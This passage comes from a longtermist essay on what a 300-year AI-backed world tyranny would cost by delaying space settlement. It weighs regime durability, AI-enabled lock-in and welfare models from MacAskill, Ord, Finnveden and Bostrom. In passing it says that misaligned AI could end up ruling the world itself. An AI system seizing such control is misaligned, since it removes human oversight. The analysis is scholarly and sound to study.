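All these figures exclude any value from galaxies that another civilisation claims, but the lives there might be as good as ours would have been. MacAskill says it is hard to judge how valuable an alien civilisation would be compared with ours. He thinks one could reasonably believe both that there is a 90% probability of aliens settling the star systems we would otherwise have settled and that their civilisation would be about as valuable as ours.

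Suppose that other civilisations would produce a share *q* of the value that we would have produced in the same galaxy. For each galaxy they claim before us, the loss is then only 1 − *q* of that value. If *q* is 0.9, the loss is a tenth of what it would be if the galaxy stayed empty. If *q* is 1, nothing is lost, and if aliens would use the galaxy better than we would, the delay does some good. But if they would fill it with suffering, *q* is negative, and losing the galaxy to them is worse than leaving it empty. Someone who cares specifically about humanity's descendants might set *q* at zero however well the aliens live.

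The fractional loss, however, is almost the same for any value of *q* below 1, because we measure it against the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct today. In a crowded universe, neighbouring civilisations would eventually settle everything that an extinct humanity left behind, so extinction would also lose about 1 − *q* for each galaxy. Both losses contain this factor, so it cancels. MacAskill makes a related point about extinction: if aliens will settle the Milky Way anyway, preventing our extinction only changes how its resources are used.

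*q* does affect how the delay compares with the suffering under the regime. In an empty universe, the delay loses far more life-years than people would live under the tyranny. If aliens would use the space just as well as we would, the territory they gain during those 300 years makes up for the territory we lose, and the suffering could easily be the greater harm.

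## Whether an AI-backed regime would last centuries, stall expansion, and then end

The loss estimates so far depend on the regime lasting 300 years, keeping everyone in the solar system and then falling. No totalitarian regime has lasted even 100 years. AI good enough to keep one in power for 300 might keep it there forever, and a ruler with such AI might prefer to settle the galaxy rather than close it off.

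### How long totalitarian regimes have lasted

| Regime | Years in power | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | 4 | Military defeat |
| Nazi Germany | 12 | Military defeat |
| Soviet Union | 74 | Reform from within, then collapse |
| North Korea | 78 so far | Still in power |

The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, from the revolution of 1917 to the Communist Party's fall in 1991, though 80,000 Hours gives 79 years. War brought down Mussolini's Italy and Imperial Japan. 80,000 Hours concludes that no oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for more than about a century.

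The Soviet Union was less stable than its dates suggest. In book chapter extracts on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Soviet state killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives after Mao Zedong died.

Caplan asks whether past totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or merely unlucky. If they were short-lived by nature, he thinks totalitarianism probably isn't a global catastrophic risk, but if they were unlucky, future rulers could learn from those regimes' mistakes and stay in power indefinitely.

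Caplan suspects that a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, and that foreign rivals make succession harder. A regime needs heirs who believe in it, but to keep up with freer countries it has to let them see how people live abroad, which weakens their belief. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites his argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem and any move towards world government, and the 300-year regime would have both.

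Anders Sandberg's analysis, which Finnveden and colleagues also mention, suggests that a cure for ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, evidently because most lose power for other reasons. This suggests that a ruler who stopped ageing but changed nothing else would be very unlikely to last 300 years. It doesn't refute Caplan, though, because Stalin and Mao had already survived wars and rivals by the time they died.

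### How AI could remove the causes of collapse

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a regime already dominated the world and had artificial general intelligence, it could deal with each of the old causes of collapse. They claim only that this is feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it.

The regime would first have to preserve the ruler's wishes. A written constitution doesn't cover questions its drafters never considered, but an AI that had learned the ruler's views in detail could answer them. So could a working copy of the ruler's brain, if engineers ever learn to run one on a computer. Computers can store either almost perfectly by keeping several copies and, for each digit, using the value that most copies share. If each copy of a digit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in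 a million. With five copies, that falls to about once in 100 million. If the copies are spread around the world, no single fire or earthquake would destroy them all.

The AI must also pursue those wishes faithfully. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face an easier version of the problem than AI developers do now. The regime could make do with AI of roughly human ability. Because it could ban all competing systems, it could use slow, expensive ones and take the time to test them thoroughly. The AI's goals also wouldn't have to match the ruler's exactly, since the ruler might still trust it more than a long line of human heirs.

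An AI that keeps learning might gradually change its goals. To prevent this, the regime could store the original version and reload it to check the decisions of its more experienced copies. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The regime could also have many copies judge the same question separately and vote, so that random changes in a few of them wouldn't change the result. If a particular argument kept changing the AI's mind, the regime could stop its systems from encountering it, or even put an end to philosophy.

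Rebellion would be much harder under an AI-backed regime. Past rulers depended on soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Strikes and desertions would not threaten a regime that ran its army, factories and power stations with loyal AI. People could threaten it only by attacking it, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them.

In 2022, Finnveden and colleagues put the cost of renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain at about $10 an hour. At that price, using that much computing power to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the bill to $7 trillion a year, and AI might also make the world much richer.

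MacAskill thinks a regime might not even need surveillance if its citizens never wanted to rebel. It could create a largely artificial population and choose that population's preferences, and it might eventually be able to shape the preferences of human children too.

New inventions have also unsettled old regimes. The printing press, for example, helped Protestantism spread. But a regime that already dominated the world could ban a dangerous invention or use it first. And if civilisation ever discovered every major technology, upheavals of this kind would stop.

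Natural disasters would be too rare to end the regime within centuries. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a 1-in-10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or about one every million years. An AI civilisation could survive many of these disasters by running on nuclear power while dust blocked out the sun.

Finnveden and colleagues admit that they haven't identified and ruled out every way an AI's goals could drift. They also worry that a highly centralised world might be more vulnerable to hacking. If developers fail to make AI pursue the goals they intend, AI systems would most likely rule the world themselves, ending the human tyranny without freeing anyone.

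Even so, they think a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years if it didn't meet aliens. They are especially confident that a civilisation could last millions of years if it stayed on Earth and gave up economic growth and new technology. A regime that forbids expansion would resemble that civilisation more than most regimes would, so regimes that stall expansion may also be the most likely to last.

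### Decades, centuries or forever

A regime that lasts for centuries and then falls must be much more stable than any totalitarian state in history, but still have some weakness that eventually brings it down.

If a regime has the same 1 in 30 chance of falling every year, it lasts 30 years on average and has only about a 3% chance of surviving a century. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the regime is 99.9% likely to last more than a thousand years. An average of 300 years requires a yearly chance of about 1 in 300, and we have no particular reason to expect AI to reduce the chance to that level and no further.

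The danger to a regime probably wouldn't stay constant, because the regime can use its time in power to strengthen its position. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

In the earlier example, a dictator turns 10 secure years into 20 more. If each later period also lasts twice as long as the one before, five periods cover 310 years. The table compares a regime whose chance of falling is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one with a regime whose chance stays at 10% per period. These probabilities are only illustrative.

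| Outcome | Chance of falling halves each period | Chance of falling stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Falls within 70 years | 17% | 27% |
| Falls after 70 to 310 years | 1.6% | 14% |
| Falls after 310 years to 1.3 million years | 0.5% | 42% |
| Lasts longer than 1.3 million years | 81% | 17% |

In the first version, the regime almost always falls early or lasts indefinitely. In the second, it has a reasonable chance of falling after some centuries, but it still has about a one-in-six chance of lasting more than a million years, because each period is so much longer than the last.

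Fast AI might make it even less likely that a regime would fall only after centuries. Finnveden and colleagues quote a prediction by Robin Hanson that copies of human minds running on computers might experience a thousand years for every calendar year. At that pace, a regime ruling such minds for 300 years would have to survive 300,000 years of their thought, invention and conflict. Any weakness would probably come to light long before the 300 years were over, and the regime would either fix it or fall.

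There are still plausible ways for a regime to end after a few centuries. MacAskill allows that a ruler might live that long and then give up power, although he thinks dictators are unlikely to reflect much on their values because nobody can force them to justify themselves. The founders might have told the AI to step down on a certain date. Or the AI's goals might drift so slowly that they take centuries to cause a crisis. A fall within decades and a regime that never ends both seem likelier to me than any of these, but that is a guess, since no AI-backed world regime has existed to test it.

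### Why a ruler might forbid expansion

Distant settlers are hard to control. News of a revolt at even the nearest star would take more than four years to reach a ruler on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues warn that people who escape a regime's territory could build their own civilisation and eventually threaten the regime. They think a dominant regime might need to reliably prevent only extremely destructive weapons and unauthorised travel to places it doesn't govern.

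Caplan's argument gives such a regime another reason to forbid space settlement. A world regime has no foreign rivals to shake its followers' faith, but a free and prosperous colony would become one. Even without attacking, the colony might weaken that faith through its broadcasts, as Western prosperity did in the Soviet Union.

Some rulers would also gain almost nothing from expanding beyond one solar system, because it can already give them the luxury, safety and obedience they want.

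### Why a ruler might hurry instead

A regime that bans unauthorised travel can still send its own ships. Finnveden and colleagues point out that escapees would probably pose no danger if the regime had already settled everywhere they could go. A ruler who fears runaway colonies therefore has a reason to expand before anyone escapes.

MacAskill adds that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, which gives any power with rivals a strong reason to hurry. A world regime has no rivals on Earth, but it might worry about aliens. It might also want copies of itself around other stars in case of a disaster at home. If it is ideologically committed to spreading as widely as possible, it would see every unclaimed galaxy as a loss.

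The cost would hardly deter it, since Armstrong and Sandberg's launch to every galaxy within reach would need only hours of the Sun's output.

Settlements also become easier to control as AI improves. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if each expedition carried AI with stable goals, its settlements could stay true to those goals without contact with home. Expeditions that later met could settle their differences by rules fixed in advance. A 300-year ban therefore makes most sense if the ruler trusts the AI to police Earth but not to govern a colony, or doesn't want anything in space. Distrust might explain a ban lasting decades, but it explains a three-century ban less well, because by then the AI would have a long record of loyalty.

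If the regime did expand, it could do far more damage than a delay would. Suppose it launched probes at nearly the speed of light soon after taking power, and fell 300 years later. Ships from the free civilisation that followed could never catch up. The regime's machines would get to almost every reachable galaxy first. If those galaxies were easy to defend, the machines could keep them under the tyranny's control even though it had ended on Earth.

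A more cautious ruler might send probes to claim territory without settling it. MacAskill describes spacecraft that build radio telescopes on arrival and wait for instructions. If the regime fell and its successors gained control of the probes, they could send new orders by radio. A signal sent 300 years late would still reach every galaxy that probes travelling noticeably slower than light could reach, so the ban on settlement need not put any galaxies out of reach.

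### How much of the delay the regime causes

A regime's years in power may be more or less than the delay it causes. If *R* is the number of years it rules, *C* the number of years civilisation then takes to recover, and *W* the number of years a free civilisation would have waited anyway, then

net delay = *R* + *C* − *W*.

If the result is negative, the net delay is zero. *W* should include only waiting that the regime's successors don't have to repeat. Time spent developing starships therefore counts only if research continues under the regime.

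The same question arises with the "long reflection" that Ord discusses in *The Precipice*. Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take time to decide what to do with the universe. Finnveden and colleagues imagine people becoming more confident of their values over hundreds of years of such thought. A free civilisation might also agree to a moratorium on settlement while it decided how to divide the stars. Otherwise, as MacAskill warns, a "finders keepers" rule could give permanent control of nearly all resources to whichever groups were strongest when settlement began.

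Most of that waiting wouldn't reduce the net delay, because a tyranny that suppresses debate would leave its successors to start their own reflection after it fell. A moratorium with a fixed end date would be different, because the years would pass whoever was in power.

The table applies the yearly loss of galaxies to several 300-year regimes.

| What happens | Net delay | Share of galaxies lost |
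|---|---|---|
| A free civilisation would have left at once, and recovery is immediate | 300 years | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Starships were 200 years away, and research continues | 100 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Recovery takes 1,000 years | 1,300 years | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A free civilisation would have reflected for 500 years, and the successors start from scratch | 300 years | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A moratorium would have lasted until a fixed date 500 years away, and the successors keep to it | None | None |

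Recovery could easily take longer than the regime lasted. If the regime had shaped what its citizens wanted, as MacAskill imagines, many of them might try to restore it.

A free civilisation that paused expansion for 300 years to think would lose exactly as many galaxies as one that a tyrant held back for 300 years. The two cases differ in what people do with the time. Anyone who considers the lost galaxies trivial when judging a long reflection should therefore consider them an equally trivial part of the case against the tyranny.

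### When nobody knows how long the regime will last

If the length of a regime is uncertain, the expected loss can be much larger than the loss from its most likely length. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the regime delays expansion by 300 years, a 9% chance of a 30,000-year delay, and a 1% chance of a 10-million-year delay. Over these timescales, the number of galaxies lost is almost proportional to the delay, so we can estimate the expected loss from the expected delay.

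| Delay | Probability | Contribution to expected delay | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 90% | 270 years | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 30,000 years | 9% | 2,700 years | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 million years | 1% | 100,000 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 100% | about 103,000 years | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The delay will probably be 300 years, but the expected loss is about 340 times the loss from a 300-year delay. The 1% chance of a 10-million-year delay accounts for 97% of the expected loss. Even a 1-in-33,000 chance of a delay that long would add as much to the expected loss as a certain 300-year delay.

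The total is still only about 0.002% of the reachable galaxies, roughly a fiftieth of the 0.1% that *Beyond Existential Risk* requires for a grand challenge. The longest delay would need a probability of about 55% to reach 0.1% on its own.

### The chance that the regime never ends

A regime that never ended would do far more damage to the long-term future than one that lasted 10 million years. If it kept civilisation in the solar system forever, civilisation would have only one of the at least 10²¹ stars within reach. On the total view, that would forfeit nearly all of the future's potential value, even if life under the regime were pleasant.

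Let *p* be the chance that the regime never ends. If permanence forfeits everything, its expected cost is simply *p*, and it outweighs the galaxies lost to a 300-year delay when

*p* > 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 18 million.

If a permanent regime forfeited only half of the future's value, the threshold would be 1 in 9 million. With the larger losses from earlier sections, it rises only to about 1 in 8 million for a civilisation that lives on fast-fading starlight, and to about 1 in a million if expanding neighbours are a billion light years away.

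Published estimates of the danger are much higher than any of these thresholds. For the next century or so, 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 25% chance that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime, a 25% chance that someone then tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3%, or 1 in 330.

The article originally put the chance of a totalitarian regime lasting forever at about 1 in 30,000. It multiplied a 10% chance of AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state gets it first, and a 1% chance that the state uses it to rule forever. Some readers objected that this was far too low, and 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback. Even the original figure is about 600 times the 1-in-18-million threshold.

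80,000 Hours says its estimate is low partly because other countries would resist. Critics reply that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War. One critic suggests there may be a more than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a significant part of the universe indefinitely.

The 1-in-330 estimate needs some discounting before we compare it with the threshold, because 80,000 Hours counts a regime as stable if it lasts for centuries or millennia, and includes cases where only one large country is lost. But even if only one in a thousand of these regimes were both worldwide and permanent, the chance of such a regime would be about 1 in 330,000, still more than 50 times the threshold. That holds even if a 300-year regime were otherwise certain to arise. If a 300-year regime were unlikely, the expected loss from it would be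 smaller and the threshold lower.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains. His estimate doesn't cover what fraction of these governments would be permanent, but if just one in 900,000 were, the 5% would be enough to reach the threshold.

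These estimates all rest on little evidence, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about its own. But the threshold is so low that the estimates could be hundreds or thousands of times too high without changing the result. Someone would have to be almost certain that an AI-backed regime would eventually fall to believe that the 300-year delay matters more than the risk of permanence. Such confidence is hard to defend given the arguments of Finnveden and colleagues.

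This affects how to judge attempts to end the tyranny early. Suppose an uprising would bring the regime down after 100 years instead of 300. Counting only the galaxies saved, that is worth 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ of the future. If planning the uprising added a 1-in-10-million chance that the regime would discover it and tighten its control forever, the expected loss would be nearly three times the gain. If the uprising instead made permanent control less likely by the same amount, that reduction would be worth nearly three times as much as the 200 years saved.

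## Assumptions on which the delay would cost far more, or almost nothing

The estimated losses so far from cosmic expansion, burning stars and rival civilisations are mostly between one part in 18 million and a few parts in a million. These estimates are based on the assumptions that the future is long, that value grows no faster than a civilisation can spread, that people who don't exist yet count fully, and that twice the resources are worth about twice as much. If some of these assumptions are wrong, the loss from the same 300-year delay could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly total.

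### The future as the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height *v*(*t*) is the value humanity produces per year at time *t*. If humanity ends at time *T*, the total value of its future is the area under the curve:

*V* = ∫ *v*(*t*) d*t*, from 0 to *T*.

On the total view, the height is the sum of everyone's well-being at that moment. Other views also fit, as long as they let us assign value to particular times and add it up.

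Ord calls a shift of the whole curve to the left an "advancement", because humanity then reaches every later stage sooner. A delay shifts the curve to the right. If the end date is fixed, a delay of *d* years pushes the last *d* years of the curve past the end, so they never happen, and leaves a gap of *d* years at the start. Ord fills the gap with a flat line at today's value. In the 300-year case, the gap contains years of tyranny instead. If each of those years is worth *r*, the delay costs about

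(*v*(*T*) − *r*) × *d*.

The delay in effect replaces the last 300 years of history with 300 years under the regime. The absolute loss therefore depends on how good those last years would have been, not on how long the future lasts or what happens in between.

To get the fractional loss, we divide by *V*, which is the average yearly value *A* times *T*. If a year under the regime is worth very little compared with a year at the end, the result is

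(*v*(*T*)/*A*) × (*d*/*T*).

When value reaches a plateau early, the first factor is 1. When value grows with the cube of time, the final year is worth four times the average, which explains the factor of four in the earlier flow examples. Ord suggests that value growing with the square of time might be a better model if each new region supplies a fixed stock of resources rather than a steady stream of light. The final year is then worth three times the average.

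Value might also peak long before the end and then decline as the stars go out. A late start would shorten the peak without delaying the decline, so the civilisation would lose 300 of its best years. If those years were worth ten times the average, a billion-year future would lose 3 × 10⁻⁶ of its total value.

### If the end moves with the delay

The date when civilisation ends might not be fixed. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), separates ends that would come at the same time regardless of progress, such as an asteroid or the Sun burning out, from ends whose timing depends on how far civilisation has developed, such as war, decadence, or a weapon more destructive than nuclear bombs and easier to obtain. If a regime froze research for 300 years, the discovery of such a weapon would also come 300 years later.

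Civilisation then has the same history it would have had anyway, with 300 years of tyranny added at the start. Ord compares an advancement of this kind to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The regime does the reverse and adds an early track, probably a bad one. Because nothing is lost from the end, the delay itself does no harm, and the regime lowers the total value only if life under it is worse than no life at all.

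Nobody knows which kind of end to expect. If the chance of a fixed end is *p*, the expected cost of the delay is

300 × (*p* × *v*(*T*) − *r*).

This is positive when *p* is greater than *r*/*v*(*T*). In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so a 10% chance of a fixed end is enough to make an advancement worthwhile. The same chance is enough to make a delay harmful if life under the regime is about as good as life today. A civilisation spread over many galaxies might produce a billion times as much value per year as Earth does now, in which case a one-in-a-billion chance would be enough. So the possibility of a moving end could greatly reduce the expected loss, but it is a weak reason to think the delay harmless.

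### Short futures

If civilisation lasts only 10,000 years, a 300-year delay takes up 3% of it.

| Length of the future | Where the figure comes from | Loss if value is constant | Loss if value grows with the cube of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | Chosen for illustration | 3% | 11% |
| 1 million years | Typical lifespan of a species | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 1 billion years | How long Earth stays habitable | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
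| 1 trillion years | A thousand times longer, around other stars | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The last three lengths are Ord's. With cubic growth, the loss from the delay is slightly above the 0.1% that *Beyond Existential Risk* requires for a grand challenge, even if the future lasts only a million years.

A civilisation that settles space is unlikely to last only 10,000 years. By then its fastest ships would have travelled thousands of light years, and something would have to kill everyone across that region at about the same time. A civilisation that never left the solar system could die out much more easily, but it would have lost nothing from a ban on leaving.

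A constant risk of extinction also makes the future short on average, but unlike a fixed end, it would leave a civilisation that survived the delay with prospects as good as it had at the start. With a risk of 1% per century, civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average, and a 300-year delay would bring a 3% chance of extinction before expansion began. That chance accounts for the whole 3% expected loss, and the 300-year case rules it out by assuming a full recovery.

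Even if a short future is very likely, the expected loss is still a small share of the expected total. Suppose civilisation has a 99% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 1% chance of lasting a billion, with constant value per year. The delay removes 300 years in either case, but the expected length is about 10 million years, almost all of it from the 1% chance. The expected loss is then 0.003% of the expected total. If value per year instead grows with the cube of time, the long future makes up even more of the total, and the loss falls to about 0.00012%.

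### Value that keeps growing by 2% a year

Exponential growth makes the delay far more costly. If value grows by 2% a year until a distant fixed end, the area under the curve is roughly proportional to 1.02^*T*. Starting 300 years late reduces it to 1.02^(*T* − 300), so the share that remains is

1.02⁻³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26%.

If value keeps doubling every 35 years, the delay destroys 99.7% of the future's value, however long the future is. Every later year is worth about 1/380 of what it would have been, and the first 35 years of delay are enough to lose half the value. Even if value grew by only one part in 300,000 a year, doubling about every 200,000 years, the delay would still destroy 0.1% of it.

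Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for long, because physical limits suggest something closer to cubic growth as civilisation spreads. Arithmetic supports his doubt. After about 2,700 years of 2% annual growth, civilisation would have to produce 10²³ times as much value per year as today, a factor as large as his highest estimate of the number of stars within reach. Light leaving Earth now would still be inside the Milky Way by then, so nearly all the growth would have to come from getting more value out of the same matter. After 10,000 years, the required factor would be 10⁸⁶.

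MacAskill agrees that this is very unlikely, but he points out that the probability isn't zero. Such growth would make the future so valuable that even a tiny chance of it could dominate an expected-value calculation. Ten thousand years of 2% growth, even at odds of one in 10³⁰, would still outweigh 10²³ stars each producing as much value as Earth does today for a trillion years. In expected value, the 300-year delay would then be almost as bad as extinction.

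MacAskill says he hates this argument. It is an example of what philosophers call fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes determine every decision. Ord compares it to Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. He adds that growth faster than exponential would make the problem worse. He isn't inclined to accept the conclusion, but admits he has no principled reason to reject it.

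I would leave this scenario out as well, partly because it implausibly implies that a one-year delay from any cause, including excessive caution, would lose about 2% of everything. But the small fractions in earlier sections depend on this judgement about which possibilities to ignore.

### What 300 years could cost people alive now

On person-affecting views, the lost galaxies hardly matter in themselves, but for people who are already alive a 300-year delay could be a disaster.

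Bostrom considered this possibility in 2003. If nobody now alive would live long enough to benefit from space settlement, its date would make no difference to them. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of living that long below about 1%, since medicine might stop ageing. Some people might then live for billions of subjective years, and even a 1% chance of that could be enormously valuable. He concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

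He also saw a possible weakness in the argument. Extra wealth does little for people whose basic needs are met, and Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less. Bostrom replied that the benefits of a longer life and a more powerful mind might not diminish in the same way.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds a model of the trade-off between speed and safety. His subject is when to launch superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), not when to settle space, but the two questions overlap because superintelligence might cure ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy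 when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%.

A second version of the model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Leaving out the risk for a moment, someone alive today can expect to live

40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40)

more years if the cure for ageing arrives after *t* years. The first term counts the years before the cure, and the second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of living to see it. With no delay the total is 1,400 years. With a delay of 300 years it is 41, a loss of 97%. The model even flatters the delay slightly, because it uses a constant death rate under which one person in 1,800 survives the 300 years.

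Safety research can't justify a delay of centuries unless the initial risk is extreme. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually months or a few years. By his formula, a 50% risk that fell by 10% a year would justify waiting about nine years. A 95% risk would justify at most about 32 years, however fast or slowly it fell.

Bostrom also tests the assumption that a life 35 times as long is 35 times as good. With the level of risk aversion he takes from health economics research, a life of 1,400 years would be worth only about 14 times as much as one of 40 years. A delay that shortened a life from 1,400 years to 40 would still remove 93% of its value.

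How much of this applies to the 300-year case depends on what the regime does with its AI:

- If it withholds life-extending medicine, or bans the research that would produce it, almost everyone alive when it takes power dies before it falls, and they lose about 97% of the life they could have had.
- If it provides the medicine and bans only space settlement, about 81% of them live to see it fall. They spend about 19% of their expected years under tyranny and can spend the rest in a free civilisation.

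A ban on leaving the solar system would do much less harm to people now alive than a ban on medicine. It could still harm them greatly if they needed the resources of other stars to live better or longer lives.

Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that about 70 years is a full life and nobody loses much by missing the next thousand. He thinks very long lives seem unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine would largely remove. He also cites evidence that old people value more life even under present conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

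The model's assumption that it doesn't matter who gets the extra years is harder to defend. Bostrom says that the risk *x* can also stand for the share of people who die at launch. Under the model, killing 96% of humanity would then be justified if it let the other 4% live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Someone with a person-affecting view could reject this conclusion by giving priority to people who would otherwise die young, or by ruling out killing some people to benefit others.

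Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI development, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that an overall verdict would need to consider other factors. Replying to comments on that paper, he says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, though it may be one part of a more complex view. Anyone who gives that stance some weight has a reason, unrelated to distant galaxies, to regard the 300-year delay as a great loss.

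### If a few good worlds are nearly enough

The delay would lose almost no value if there were an upper limit on how good the future could be and a modest civilisation could get close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderful, free lives on Earth or beyond it. Most of us would not trade this utopia for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better, which suggests that the utopia already has a large share of the value any future could have.

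Value could be a function of total well-being that rises steeply at first and then levels off, such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which never exceeds 1. Suppose the utopia's total well-being is 2 on some scale, and settling the galaxies would raise it to 10. Value would then rise from 0.96 to 0.999999996. If a 300-year delay removed 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the larger total, value would fall by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The lost galaxies would matter about 12 million times less than on the total view.

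The loss depends on whether the limit applies to the whole of history or to each year separately. If each year has its own limit, a bigger civilisation adds little value, but a longer-lasting one still adds a lot. Replacing 300 years of utopia with 300 years of tyranny would then lose 300 years' worth of value, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the value of a billion-year future. That loss would come from life under the regime rather than from the ban on expansion.

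*Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons for not relying on a limit. The first is that the limit would have to lie within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that we aren't already near it. If we were, there would be little reason to care about the long-term future.

A limit on total value also makes our choices depend on things that seem irrelevant. Whether an action is worthwhile today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, or on how many happy aliens there are in galaxies we will never see, because their well-being would affect how close the total already is to the limit.

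If the universe already contains an enormous amount of well-being, the limit may make no practical difference. Let *B* be the well-being that exists anyway and *x* the amount humanity adds. If *x* is small compared with *B*, any smooth curve is nearly straight over that short stretch, so

*f*(*B* + *x*) − *f*(*B*) ≈ *f*′(*B*) × *x*.

Removing 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ of *x* then removes the same fraction of the value humanity adds, so someone who believes in the limit should judge the delay much as a supporter of the total view would.

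Suffering is the most serious problem for this view, because its badness seems to have no similar limit. If the solar system were full of beings in agony, ten times as many would seem about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make humanity's survival bad on average. On such a view, a delay that put a thousand galaxies out of reach could be a small benefit, because it would remove them from the worst futures while taking almost nothing from the best.

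These objections show that someone who thinks lost galaxies hardly matter has to accept awkward conclusions elsewhere, but not that value always increases in proportion to resources.

### Whether the relative loss is what matters

Ord argued in *The Precipice* that we should judge delay by the relative loss it causes, and that this loss is too small to justify haste. His trajectory framework leads to a similar rule, since comparing two ways of changing the long-term future often means comparing percentages. On the total view, though, we can't conclude from a small percentage that a loss is too small to care about.

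| What happens | Share of the future lost | Galaxies lost, or their equivalent, out of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300-year delay | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 |
| One-in-a-million risk of extinction | 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 |
| One-in-a-thousand risk of extinction | 0.1% | 20 million |
| Every future year is 5% less valuable | 5% | 1 billion |

Dividing every number by 20 billion doesn't change their order, so both columns rank the rows the same way. The delay looks negligible in the table only because the other rows are worse. Ending the regime even a year early would save about four galaxies, and on the total view the value of their potential inhabitants' lives would outweigh almost any benefit to the eight billion people alive today.

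Ord's claim makes sense in its original context, where the choice was between haste and caution. Caution can reduce the risk of extinction, and that gain is much larger than the loss from the delay it causes. If someone could shorten the delay without affecting any of the larger risks, the small size of the fraction lost would be no reason to hold back.

How easily people can affect each loss matters too. The expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is about 18 times the loss from the 300-year delay, so preventing the delay would be the better use of effort only if it were more than 18 times easier than removing that risk. Ord thinks that advancing all human progress by even a year might take as much work as everyone alive does in a year. MacAskill replies that some single events, such as a collapse of civilisation or a long period of stagnation, could cause far longer delays.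 A world tyranny would be a similar event, so preventing one might save centuries with much less effort than Ord's comparison suggests.

Average percentages can rank policies wrongly when the size of the future is uncertain. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 unit or 1 million units. One policy saves 3% of the small future and nothing of the large one, while another saves 0.01% of the large future and nothing of the small one. The first saves a higher percentage on average, 1.5% against 0.005%. But the second saves an expected 50 units and the first only 0.015, so the second is over 3,000 times better on the total view. We have to divide the expected loss by the expected total, as in the calculation for short futures, to get a fraction that ranks policies correctly.

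Someone could still hold that what matters is the share of its potential that humanity achieves. The fraction would then measure the loss directly, and a 300-year delay would be trivial whatever the alternatives. But on that view, if astronomers discovered that the reachable universe held twice as many galaxies as they thought, losing a thousand inhabited galaxies would become half as bad, even though the same number of people would miss out on life.
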